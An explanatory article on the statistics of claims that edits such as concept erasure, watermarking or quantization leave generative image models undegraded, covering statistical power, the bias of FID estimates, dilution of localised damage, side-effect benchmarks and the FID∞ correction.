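# Sample size, estimator bias and claims of no degradation in generative model evaluation

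## What a claim of no degradation is, and the statistics needed to judge it

Generative models produce images, text or other data by sampling from a distribution learned from examples. Developers often modify a trained model, for example to stop it drawing nudity or to hide a watermark in its output, and want its other behaviour to stay the same. A claim of no degradation is a claim that this other behaviour has not changed, or has changed too little to matter. The usual evidence is that a metric has nearly the same value for the original and modified models.

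Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Forget-It-All*. They removed explicit content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public text-to-image model, by switching off a small share of its internal connections. They then ran the model on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures and counted the exposed body regions that a nudity detector found. To check the model's performance on other content, they computed two scores using captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the generated images, as a group, differ from real photographs. CLIP score measures how well each image fits its caption. The table gives their figures for the original model, their method, and two earlier erasure methods, FMN and ESD.

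| Model | Exposed regions found | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| After Forget-It-All | 32 | 14.02 | 31.18 |
| After FMN | 448 | 13.54 | 30.43 |
| After ESD | 315 | 14.41 | 30.69 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the images keep their quality, and they may be right. But the FMN row is odd because, taken literally, it means that an attempt to remove nudity made the model's pictures of ordinary scenes half a point more realistic. FID may also move by half a point between one fresh set of images and the next, and the table has no error bars to show whether it does. If it does, the agreement to within 0.02 is partly luck.

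### The interventions, and why safety work depends on them

An intervention here is any change to a trained model or to how a developer serves it. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, edits the weights or steers the sampling so that the model stops producing a chosen object, style or person. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the standard check as a comparison of image quality and text alignment before and after erasure. Watermarking plants a hidden signal in the output so that a detector can recognise it. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports no differences in FID or CLIP score and cites this as confirmation that the watermarked images are similar in quality. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Safety fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of safe behaviour,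 and the evidence that it causes no degradation is usually accuracy on benchmarks of general ability.

Developers are less likely to adopt a safeguard that damages the model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. It counts unwillingness to accept this tax among the ways a safety technique can fail, because a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to go ahead without the safeguard. Some tax may be normal for language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" brings. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its ability more.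 "Inevitably" may be too strong, but this literature gives reason to expect some loss, so a report of no loss is persuasive only if the measurement could have detected one.

### A pass rate from 100 items

Whether a measurement could have found a loss is a statistical question. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model succeeds at some kind of task, so they draw 100 items at random, and the model passes 80. The estimand is the true quantity that the evaluation is meant to measure, here the pass rate over all items of that kind. The 80% pass rate on the sample is an estimate of it.

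Even in this simple case, the estimand needs to be stated. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The developer in the example wants to measure generalized accuracy.

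With another 100 items, the same model might pass 77 or 84. The variance of an estimate is the average squared distance of such results from their mean. Its square root is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies when the whole measurement is repeated. For a pass rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4 percentage points for 80% on 100 items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from 72% to 88% in this example. If the developer repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

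Bias, a separate problem, is the average of an estimator over repeated samples minus the true value. A measured pass rate has no bias, but squaring the difference between two models' measured pass rates introduces one. Suppose both models have a true pass rate of 80%, so the true squared difference is zero. Their measured rates will nearly always differ a little, and a square cannot be negative, so the estimates average 32 squared percentage points with 100 items per model and 3.2 with 1,000. Averaging more repeats of the 100-item comparison brings the result closer to 32, so reducing the bias takes larger samples or an estimator that corrects for it.

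Suppose the developer now edits the model, lowering its true pass rate from 80% to 75%, and tests it on 100 fresh items. In an ordinary significance test, the developer decides whether to reject an assumption called the null hypothesis, which here is that the two models have the same true pass rate. A type I error, or false alarm, is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and by convention the probability of this is held to 5%. A type II error, or miss, is failing to reject it when it is false. Power is the probability that a test reaches a positive conclusion when that conclusion is true, which here means the probability of reporting a difference when there is one.

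The comparison in the example has very low power. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is 5.9 points, so only an observed gap of about 11.6 points or more counts as significant. A true drop of 5 points produces a gap that large about 14% of the time. About one time in five, the damaged model scores the same as the original or higher. To raise the power to 80%, the developer would need roughly 1,100 items per model, though running both models on the same items usually reduces the number needed.

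Suppose the developer finds no significant difference. The chance of that result was 95% if the edit was harmless and 86% if it lowered performance by 5 points, so the result is very weak evidence that the edit was harmless. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the change is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, because its null hypothesis is that the change is at least that large.

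### From pass rates to FID

Most prompts have no single correct image, so an evaluator cannot just count passes. Instead, evaluators usually feed each image to a fixed neural network and record the activations of one layer. This list of numbers is the image's embedding, and images with similar content tend to have embeddings close together. A distributional metric compares the distributions of two sets of embeddings, such as one from generated images and one from photographs.

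FID is the best known of these metrics. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, took their embeddings from the last pooling layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier, which yields 2,048 numbers per image. For practical reasons they kept only the mean and the covariance of each cloud. They then treated both clouds as Gaussian (the multidimensional bell curve) and used the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, which is the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other:

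$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the generated images' embeddings, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those of the real ones. The squared distance between the means grows when the generated images differ from real ones on average, for example if they are all too smooth. A covariance matrix records how widely each of the 2,048 features varies and which features vary together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root. The trace term is zero when the two covariances are equal, and it grows when the generated images are less varied than real ones, or varied in other ways. With a single feature, the trace term is $(s - s_w)^2$, where $s$ and $s_w$ are the standard deviations. If the means are 3 and 1 and the standard deviations are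 2 and 1, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

The formula uses the true means and covariances, which are unknown, so evaluators substitute the sample means and covariances. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that this plug-in estimator is probably the most common one and has a substantial bias at finite sample sizes. The squared difference of pass rates shows how such a bias can arise in a simpler case, with two numbers to estimate instead of the about 2.1 million separate means and covariances that FID needs.

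Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises steadily as images get worse. Using 50,000 images, they blurred and swirled photographs of faces, added noise, pasted black rectangles over them, and swapped some of them for unrelated pictures. These disturbances were large, and even the mildest contamination they tried replaced a quarter of the faces. Their experiment is good evidence that FID responds to gross damage, but claims of no degradation depend on whether a change of a few tenths is meaningful, which the experiment does not show.

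The main alternative is Kernel Inception Distance (KID), proposed in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018). KID is an unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy between two sets of images, computed from their Inception embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy is a distance that compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity across the two sets.

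### Three ways a claim can fail

A claim of no degradation can fail because the evaluators measured the wrong quantity, measured the right quantity with bias, or measured it with so much noise that an unchanged score is uninformative.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a kind of damage that an average over ordinary captions can easily hide. After an edit that erased "bench", a prompt that mentioned a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The attribute leaked from the erased object to one that the edit was supposed to preserve, and this happened with every erasure method in the comparison. A larger sample of ordinary captions would not help much, since few of them would trigger this leakage.

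A claim of no degradation also depends on what the edited model is compared with. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) argues that the model provider is responsible for good images, while a watermark's designer has to preserve the original model's properties, whatever they are. FID against real photographs is relevant to the provider's responsibility. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what the designer is responsible for, because it computes FID between the edited model's images and the original model's. These two FIDs have different estimands, so their values can't be meaningfully compared.

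The plug-in estimator tends to overestimate FID, and this bias is larger when there are fewer images. In some settings, Chen and colleagues found that it was noticeably above bias-corrected estimates even with 300,000 images. The *FID* documentation page of eval-learn, a toolkit for testing unlearning methods, gives 10 to 30 as the typical range for an unmodified Stable Diffusion model and treats values above 50 as a sign of significant degradation. These thresholds mean little unless the number of images is also fixed, because a smaller sample can raise the score of an unedited model. Using the same number of images before and after an edit does not necessarily cancel the bias, because *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) warns that the bias depends on the particular generator, and an edit changes the generator.

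Papers differ on how large a change in FID matters. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes a rise from 18.45 to 18.97, on 10,000 images, as a worsening. *OptMark* (2025), a watermarking paper, calls image quality unaffected when FID rises from 124.3 to 127.4. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) uses 5,000 images and calls shifts of up to 1.82% comparable. Any of these readings could be right, but judging them requires knowing how far the score would have moved if nothing had changed, which a pair of point estimates can't show.

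Some authors do supply it. *Q-Drift* (2026) presents a correction for quantized image models and tests it in seven settings. In one of them, quantization had raised FID from 24.77 to 29.17, and the correction lowered it to 27.64. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in FID that the correction produces, calculated by the bootstrap, which recomputes a result on many random resamplings of the data. In six settings the whole interval lies below zero, so the improvement is larger than resampling noise would explain. In the seventh, a model called FLUX.1-dev, the interval includes zero. That alone does not show that the correction made no difference there, because it also matters how wide the interval is. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 would support a claim that little had changed, but one from −5 to 5 would not.

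## Equal distance from real images does not mean unchanged behaviour

An edited model and the original can have exactly the same FID against real photographs and still behave very differently, because two distributions can be equally far from a third and also far from each other. This would be true even if a developer could generate unlimited images, so that FID had neither bias nor noise.

A reference set of street photographs might be half day scenes and half night scenes. Suppose the original model generates only day scenes and the edited model generates only night scenes, all equally convincing. Each model misses half of the reference set, so both have the same squared MMD from the photographs, a quarter of the squared MMD between day and night scenes. Their FIDs are also equal if the day and night embeddings have the same spread around their means. Yet the edit has changed every image,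 and the squared MMD between the two models is four times that between either model and the photographs.

Two models with nearly equal FID scores against real images can still differ greatly from each other. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so by that measure two models can be as far apart as the sum of their distances from the photographs. In the Forget-It-All table, the original model scored 14.04 and the edited one 14.02. If these are the true values, the FID between the two models could be anywhere from almost zero to about 56.

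### Three quantities that could stay the same

Let $P$ be the distribution of the original model's outputs, $Q$ that of the edited model's outputs, and $R$ that of real images. A claim of no degradation could be about any of three estimands:

- the change in distance from real data, $d(Q,R)-d(P,R)$;
- the distance between the models, $d(P,Q)$;
- the prompt-by-prompt change, which compares the two models' outputs separately for each prompt and then averages.

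Imagine an edit that makes a model draw dogs when users ask for cats, and cats when they ask for dogs. If the test prompts request both animals equally often, the pool of images is the same as before. The distance between the models is then zero, and so is the change in distance from real data. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would show at once that the model is broken. (So would CLIP score.)

Papers on concept erasure use all three, and often call more than one of them "FID". *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) generates 10,000 or 30,000 images from COCO captions and compares them with real COCO photographs. *TRCE* (2025) also uses COCO captions, but computes FID between the original model's images and the edited model's, so it measures the distance between the models. *SPEED* (2025) makes the same comparison separately for each neighbouring concept. When its method erased three cartoon characters instead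 of one, the FID between the original and edited models' images of Pikachu, which the edit was supposed to leave alone, rose from 16.81 to 21.40. With UCE, an earlier method, it rose from 19.06 to 29.20.

*One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), which introduced the erasure method SPM, compares a model's pictures before and after erasure for individual prompts. After Hokusai's *Great Wave* was erased, the similarity was 0.99 for *Girl with a Pearl Earring* but 0.77 for Hokusai's *Red Fuji*. A lower similarity shows that the model's behaviour has changed on that prompt, though not necessarily for the worse, since a different picture of Mount Fuji may be just as good.

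To check a claim that the edit left other behaviour unchanged, it is more relevant to measure the distance between the original and edited models' outputs than the change in distance from real data. Measuring how the output changes for each prompt is better still.

### Why a small share of ruined outputs hardly moves the score

Most edits don't alter every picture. Suppose an edit ruins the outputs for a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts and leaves the rest unchanged. Let $A$ be the distribution of outputs on the unaffected prompts, $B$ the distribution of original outputs on the affected prompts, and $D$ the distribution of the ruined outputs that replace them.

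A kernel measures the similarity of two images as the inner product of two feature vectors. Write $\mu_P$ for the average feature vector under $P$, and likewise for the other distributions. MMD is the distance between two such averages. For the two models the averages are

$$\mu_P=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_A+\varepsilon\mu_B,\qquad \mu_Q=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_A+\varepsilon\mu_D.$$

The unaffected part cancels when one subtracts them, which leaves $\mu_Q-\mu_P=\varepsilon(\mu_D-\mu_B)$. Squaring the length of this vector gives

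$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(B,D).$$

So if an edit completely changes 1% of outputs, the squared MMD between the models is one ten-thousandth of the squared MMD between the changed images and the ones they replaced. The squared difference of means in FID shrinks by the same factor. Averaging squared MMDs prompt by prompt dilutes the damage much less, because that average is proportional to $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$. Testing only the affected prompts avoids the dilution, but the evaluator has to guess which ones they are.

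The change in distance from real data follows a different rule:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,R)-\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)=2\varepsilon\,\langle\mu_P-\mu_R,\;\mu_D-\mu_B\rangle+\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(B,D).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the term linear in $\varepsilon$ usually dominates. Its sign depends on the angle between the vector from the real data to the original model and the vector along which the damage moves the model's average. The damage raises the score if the two point the same way, and lowers it, improving it, if they point in opposite directions, because the average then moves towards the real data. If they are at right angles, or if the original model matched the real data perfectly, the linear term is zero and only the tiny quadratic term remains.

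Suppose the original model's squared MMD from real data is 0.01 and the squared MMD between ruined and original outputs is 0.25. Ruining 1% of outputs can then move the score anywhere from 0.0090 to 0.0110, depending only on the angle. In the most favourable case, the score stays below the original's until the edit has ruined 40% of outputs. At that point the two models tie, with the edited one on the far side of the real data, as in the streets example.

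A better score than the original model's is therefore not evidence of preservation, though researchers sometimes treat it as such. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) measures preservation partly by how much an edit raises a kernel distance on CLIP embeddings, and gives full marks if the distance falls. *MACE* (2024), which introduced the erasure method of that name, is more cautious. Its edit against nudity lowered FID from 14.04 to 13.42 and CLIP score from 31.34 to 29.41. The paper notes that such fine-tuning often moves the two scores in no consistent direction, as a linear term of either sign would. It then accepts any values within a "reasonable range" without defining it.

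*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) contains what looks like a real case of damage improving the score. It uses several methods to erase art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and computes FID against 40,504 COCO photographs. With the method ESD, FID improved from 111.10 to 86.44, but the model became worse at styles similar to the erased one. A classifier recognised the requested style in 20.0% of those images, down from 68.7%. The likely reason is that paintings are far from photographs, so a model that has lost its styles draws pictures closer to the reference set. Some of the improvement comes from the intended erasure, because the generated images included attempts at the erased style. The opposite happened when the method CA erased brand logos. FID worsened from 97.00 to 112.85, although the share of similar logos the model drew correctly rose from 39.2% to 46.0%. *EMMA* nonetheless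 concludes from the FID scores that most methods preserve image quality.

### What happens to the neighbours of an erased concept

Current tools still present FID on ordinary captions as the check for collateral damage. The eval-learn documentation says that FID captures "whether unlearning has degraded the model's overall generation quality". It warns that FID alone is insufficient, but the only reason given is that FID cannot show whether the target concept is gone. Several recent benchmarks test for damage more directly, with prompts that are close to the erased concept or harder to satisfy.

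The erasure method AdvUnlearn allows a fairly close comparison. Its paper, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), reports that after Van Gogh's style was erased, the model had an FID of 16.96 on 10,000 COCO captions, against 16.70 for the original, and a CLIP score of 0.308 against 0.311. It concludes that the method did not sacrifice the model's usefulness. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the same base model and tested it with prompts for artists whose style resembles the erased artist's, such as Cézanne after the erasure of Van Gogh. Averaged over the paper's set of artists, a CLIP classifier recognised the requested artist in 69.0% of the original model's images and 27.4% of the edited model's. Both findings can be true because hardly any COCO captions mention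 these artists.

Their benchmark, EraseBench, covers more than 100 concepts, with over ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised a concept that the edit was meant to keep. "Paired concepts" are ones that usually appear with the erased concept, such as the moon when the edit erased the sun.

| Model | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
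|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE's losses on objects and paired concepts are smaller than the uncertainties of 3 to 5 points that the paper reports for them. The other methods' losses are far larger. To check the classifier, Amara and colleagues had a language model write questions about each prompt and answer them from the image. For concepts that the edit should have kept, the average score fell from 77.6% to between 67.9% and 74.3% for the three methods they tried, and each drop was significant at the 1% level in a paired test. Eleven people from the researchers' institution compared images side by side and also preferred the quality of the original model's images.

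*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, the source of the wooden bird described earlier, introduces the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE). Its 5,056 prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. The researchers generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 per model, using the same random seeds before and after each edit. For concepts outside the erased set, the original model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure this fell to between 53% and 67%, depending on the erasure method and the model that checked the images. The drop was largest for concepts closest to the target. The wooden-bird problem also became more common. When a prompt gave the erased object an attribute, that attribute appeared on the other object in about 36% of the original model's images and 52% to 62% of the edited models' images.

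SEE and EraseBench give different estimates of how harmful some methods are. UCE loses about two points on similar objects in EraseBench and about 25 in SEE. The benchmarks use different prompts, and SEE's, which include "a small red wooden car", may be harder for an edited model. Any figure for the damage a method does probably applies only to the prompts used to measure it.

In both benchmarks, the FID scores come from other papers, which used somewhat different edits. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by measuring FID and damage in the same study. It compares 17 methods or variants for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each one, the researchers computed FID on 10,000 COCO captions and tested composition, meaning whether the model draws the right number of objects in the right colours and positions. They left out any prompt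 that mentioned nudity. The table shows a selection of the results, with composition as the mean score on the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark.

| Model | FID | Composition | Change in composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.87 | 0.321 | |
| EAP | 17.46 | 0.299 | −6.7% |
| FMN | 17.71 | 0.310 | −3.5% |
| RECE | 17.78 | 0.304 | −5.1% |
| ADV | 18.48 | 0.203 | −36.6% |
| ResAlign-u | 18.49 | 0.312 | −2.8% |
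| Scissorhands | 49.49 | 0.118 | −63.2% |
| EraseDiff | 73.11 | 0.052 | −83.7% |

ADV and ResAlign-u differ by 0.01 in FID, yet one lost more than a third of its composition score and the other almost none. EAP, FMN and RECE have better FIDs than the original and somewhat worse composition. Fourteen of the 17 edits have an FID between 17.46 and 19.10, and the published table gives a rank correlation of about 0.3 between good FID and good composition among them. That is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few methods.

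Results from a second benchmark in the same study suggest how ADV could do so much harm while worsening FID so little. The ADV model succeeded slightly more often than the original when asked for one object (93.1% against 92.5%), but much less often when asked for two (19.9% against 35.1%). FID is computed without the prompt, and an image that leaves out one of two requested objects can still look like a good photograph.

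The small differences in the table are less reliable. The paper gives no error bars, and several edits apparently improved the model by more than 10% on the object shapes part of the composition benchmark, so a loss of 3% or 5% may be noise. A loss of 36.6% is much harder to explain as noise, especially since ADV was worse than the original in all eight categories.

The captions explain much of the pattern. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most concepts in COCO are only weakly related to the erased one, so scores on its captions miss damage to closely related concepts. This is the dilution effect with a very small $\varepsilon$. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) notes that one reason earlier work left FID out of some experiments is that, on a general dataset, it typically varies little with the concept erased. If almost any erasure leaves the score nearly unchanged, we can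 learn little about a particular erasure from a stable score.

Testing concepts close to the edited one is a partial remedy. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) compared images from before and after an edit for 24 other concepts per target, eight near the target in meaning, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. Edits that targeted an object mostly damaged near concepts, while edits that targeted an artist's style damaged a wider range. An evaluator who checks only similar artists is therefore likely to miss some of the damage.

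### What Inception embeddings leave out

The distances above depend only on embeddings, so a change that doesn't alter the embeddings doesn't affect them, however many images the evaluator generates. Inception-v3 was trained to classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and its embeddings mostly keep information that helps with that task.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, asked more than 1,000 paid participants to judge whether images were real or generated. They collected 207,000 responses covering 41 models, and no existing metric correlated strongly with how often people were fooled. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced FID suggested a cause, since the important regions in portraits were typically outside the face and those in bedrooms centred on a single object. Replacing Inception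 with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, largely resolved the disagreement with human judges. Fréchet and kernel distances on the same embedding ranked the models almost identically, so KID shares FID's weakness.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) shows that FID can improve without any change to the generator. Selecting images from a generator's output so that Inception's predicted classes occurred as often as they did among real images improved FID by about 10% on several datasets. An edit to a model that happens to shift the mix of objects in its images could raise or lower FID by as much without making the images better or worse.

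Later work casts doubt on whether a newer network solves the problem. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that training for recognition teaches a network to ignore texture, sharpness and local coherence, which people notice, and that versions of FID built on CLIP or DINO inherit this insensitivity. It can't be total, since Heusel and colleagues found that FID rises when they blur photographs, but the argument gives reason to doubt that a small loss of sharpness would noticeably change FID.

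FID also misses any difference that leaves the means and covariances equal, whatever network produced the embeddings. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a standard Gaussian and a uniform distribution over a cube with sides from $-\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt3$. They have the same mean and covariance, so the formula gives a distance of zero. KID's cubic kernel compares moments up to the third, which also match here, so its true value would be zero too.

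In *What FID Hides* (2026), researchers started from noise and adjusted 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images were unrecognisable, yet their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 of a second set of real photographs. Nobody tunes a safety edit this way, so the experiment shows only what is possible. Training a generator on the metric is a milder and more realistic version. *FeaTok* (2026) describes a generator whose FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81 after further training on Inception features, although its samples were not the best. The result comes from *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), which reports that the images improved on the base model's but were not necessarily better than those of some generators with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5.

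### What FID on ordinary captions is good for

The usual check is still useful because it needs no labels or knowledge of which concepts are at risk, and it works for any edit. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) lists many of the known faults of FID but still calls automated metrics an "essential, reproducible baseline", often indispensable where large human studies are impractical.

FID does detect severe damage. In the study by Komaei Koma and colleagues, the two methods that damaged composition most, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, also had by far the worst FIDs. In *MACE*, using UCE to erase 100 artists at once raised FID from 14.04 to 77.72. The AdvUnlearn paper found that applying ESD to the part of the model that encodes the prompt, instead of the part that generates the image, raised FID from 16.70 to 59.10. A developer who sees a jump like that can reject the edit without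 running more demanding tests.

A standard metric also lets researchers compare methods across papers. For example, the figures for the original model and for ESD in the Forget-It-All table are identical to those *MACE* reported two years earlier. But such comparisons work only if the papers follow the same procedure in detail. The AdvUnlearn paper and Komaei Koma and colleagues both measured the FID of the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10,000 COCO captions, and got 16.70 and 17.87. That gap of 1.17 is larger than the change in FID from 13 of the 17 edits that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested.

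## Why FID estimates are biased, and how the bias can be reduced

With a finite number of images, the usual estimate of FID is too high on average, even for a generator whose images match real ones perfectly. A single feature is enough to show why. Suppose an image's embedding is just one number, and for real images this number follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator knows this reference distribution exactly. The generator's images follow the same distribution, so the true FID is 0. The evaluator generates $n$ images and finds that their embeddings have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The plug-in estimate of FID is then

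$$m^2+(s-1)^2.$$

By chance, $m$ will differ a little from 0 and $s$ from 1. Squares cannot be negative, so the estimate is always above the true value. On average, $m^2$ is $1/n$ and $(s-1)^2$ is about $1/(2n)$, so the bias is about $1.5/n$, or 0.015 with 100 images. This is a special case of a formula that Bińkowski and colleagues derived for one-dimensional normal distributions. If the evaluator also has to estimate the reference distribution from $n$ real images, the formula gives a bias of about $3/n$. When the true FID is above 0, a single estimate can be too low, but the average is still too high.

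### From one feature to 2,048

Inception embeddings have 2,048 features. If the evaluator knew that the features were independent, the bias would simply add up to $1.5d/n$ for $d$ features. But FID uses the whole covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of features. When the features are in fact independent, the true value of each of these entries is 0, while the sample value is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ away from it. An error in either direction raises the FID estimate, by about $1/(2n)$ on average. With $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, the total bias is

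$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{1.5\,d}{n}+\frac{d(d-1)}{4n}.$$

With 10,000 images, this comes to 0.00015 for one feature, 0.26 for 100 features and more than 100 for 2,048.

The approximation follows from an expansion of FID by Chen and colleagues and assumes that every feature has a variance of 1. Two independent features with variances $v$ and $w$ together contribute $vw/((v+w)n)$ to the bias, which is less than the smaller variance divided by $n$. The bias therefore depends mainly on how many directions in the embedding vary appreciably. Measured biases on Inception features are far below 100, probably because most directions vary little. The bias also depends on the generator, because an edit that makes images more or less varied changes the variances.

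Chen and colleagues proved that, for general Gaussian embeddings with bounded variances and a bounded distance between the means, the bias of the FID estimate can be as large as $d^2/n$, up to constant factors. The variance of the FID estimate is at most $d/n+d^2/n^2$, also up to constant factors. The bias grows faster with $d$ because errors in the covariance entries all shift the estimate in the same direction, while random fluctuations around the average partly cancel.

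Repeated FID estimates can agree closely with one another while all being far from the true value. Bińkowski and colleagues computed the FID between the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Both sets come from the same source, so the true distance should be close to 0. With 10,000 images, the estimate was about 8.1, and its standard deviation over 100 repetitions was below 0.5. In the same paper, held-out photographs of bedrooms scored 2.49 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Error bars from repeated sampling do not include the bias, so a narrow error bar is not evidence that the score is accurate.

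### Why no estimator is exactly unbiased

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no correction to the formula can completely remove the bias in FID estimates. Some other quantities do have such a correction, such as variance, where dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias.

Their proof considers a generator that mixes two distributions. It draws each image from $P_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. Suppose first that an estimator uses only two images. Its average value is

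$$(1-\alpha)^2E_{00}+2\alpha(1-\alpha)E_{01}+\alpha^2E_{11},$$

where $E_{00}$ is its average when both images come from $P_0$, $E_{01}$ when one comes from each, and $E_{11}$ when both come from $P_1$. These three numbers do not depend on $\alpha$, so the whole expression is a quadratic polynomial in $\alpha$. By the same reasoning, the average of any estimator that uses $n$ images is a polynomial of degree at most $n$.

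The true FID does not follow a polynomial as $\alpha$ varies. Let the reference and $P_0$ both be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $P_1$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The mixture then has variance $1+3\alpha$, and its FID is

$$\left(\sqrt{1+3\alpha}-1\right)^2=2+3\alpha-2\sqrt{1+3\alpha}.$$

No polynomial equals this square root for all $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An estimator may have the right average for some mixtures, but it must be wrong for others. (Squared MMD is a quadratic in $\alpha$, so the argument does not apply to it.)

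The proof relies on mixtures of normal distributions, so it does not rule out an estimator that is unbiased when the embeddings are exactly normal. Bińkowski and colleagues note this, but they consider a practical unbiased estimator impossible because real embeddings clearly aren't normal. The proof also does not rule out an estimator whose bias is close to zero. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* points out that polynomials of high degree can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. With 50,000 images the degree can be as high as 50,000, so the remaining bias could be extremely small.

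### FID∞: extrapolating to infinitely many images

The same paper proposes a correction called FID∞, which estimates the score that a generator would get with infinitely many images. FID is a smooth function of averages over images, namely the average of each feature and of each product of two features. Take the simplest case, a smooth function $G$ of one average. Let $x$ be the true average and $\xi$ the sampling error, which has mean 0 and variance $C/n$. A Taylor expansion gives

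$$\mathbb{E}[G(x+\xi)]\approx G(x)+\frac{G''(x)}{2}\cdot\frac{C}{n}.$$

The term proportional to $\xi$ averages to zero, but the term proportional to $\xi^2$ does not. The bias is therefore $K/n$ for some constant $K$, plus smaller terms of order $1/n^2$. An evaluator can estimate the true FID without knowing $K$ by plotting FID against $1/n$. The points should lie close to a straight line with slope $K$, and the line's height at $1/n=0$ is the estimate.

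The procedure is:

1. Generate a pool of images, for example 50,000, and compute their embeddings.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 up to the size of the pool.
3. For each size, shuffle the pool, take that many images from it and compute the plug-in FID.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores as a function of $1/n$.
5. Read off the height of the line at $1/n=0$.

For example, suppose the true FID is 10 and the bias is $60{,}000/n$. The plug-in estimate then averages 13 with 20,000 images and 11.5 with 40,000. Doubling the sample size halves $1/n$ and lowers the average by 1.5. Extrapolating linearly to $1/n=0$ lowers it by another 1.5, which gives $2\times11.5-13=10$, the true FID.

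The paper tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the score at 100,000 images, with 50 runs for each of five generative adversarial networks (GANs, an older type of image generator). The predictions were close to the measured scores. This is a meaningful test because going from 50,000 to 100,000 images covers half of the remaining distance to $1/n=0$. The other half can't be checked, because nobody can measure the score with infinitely many images.

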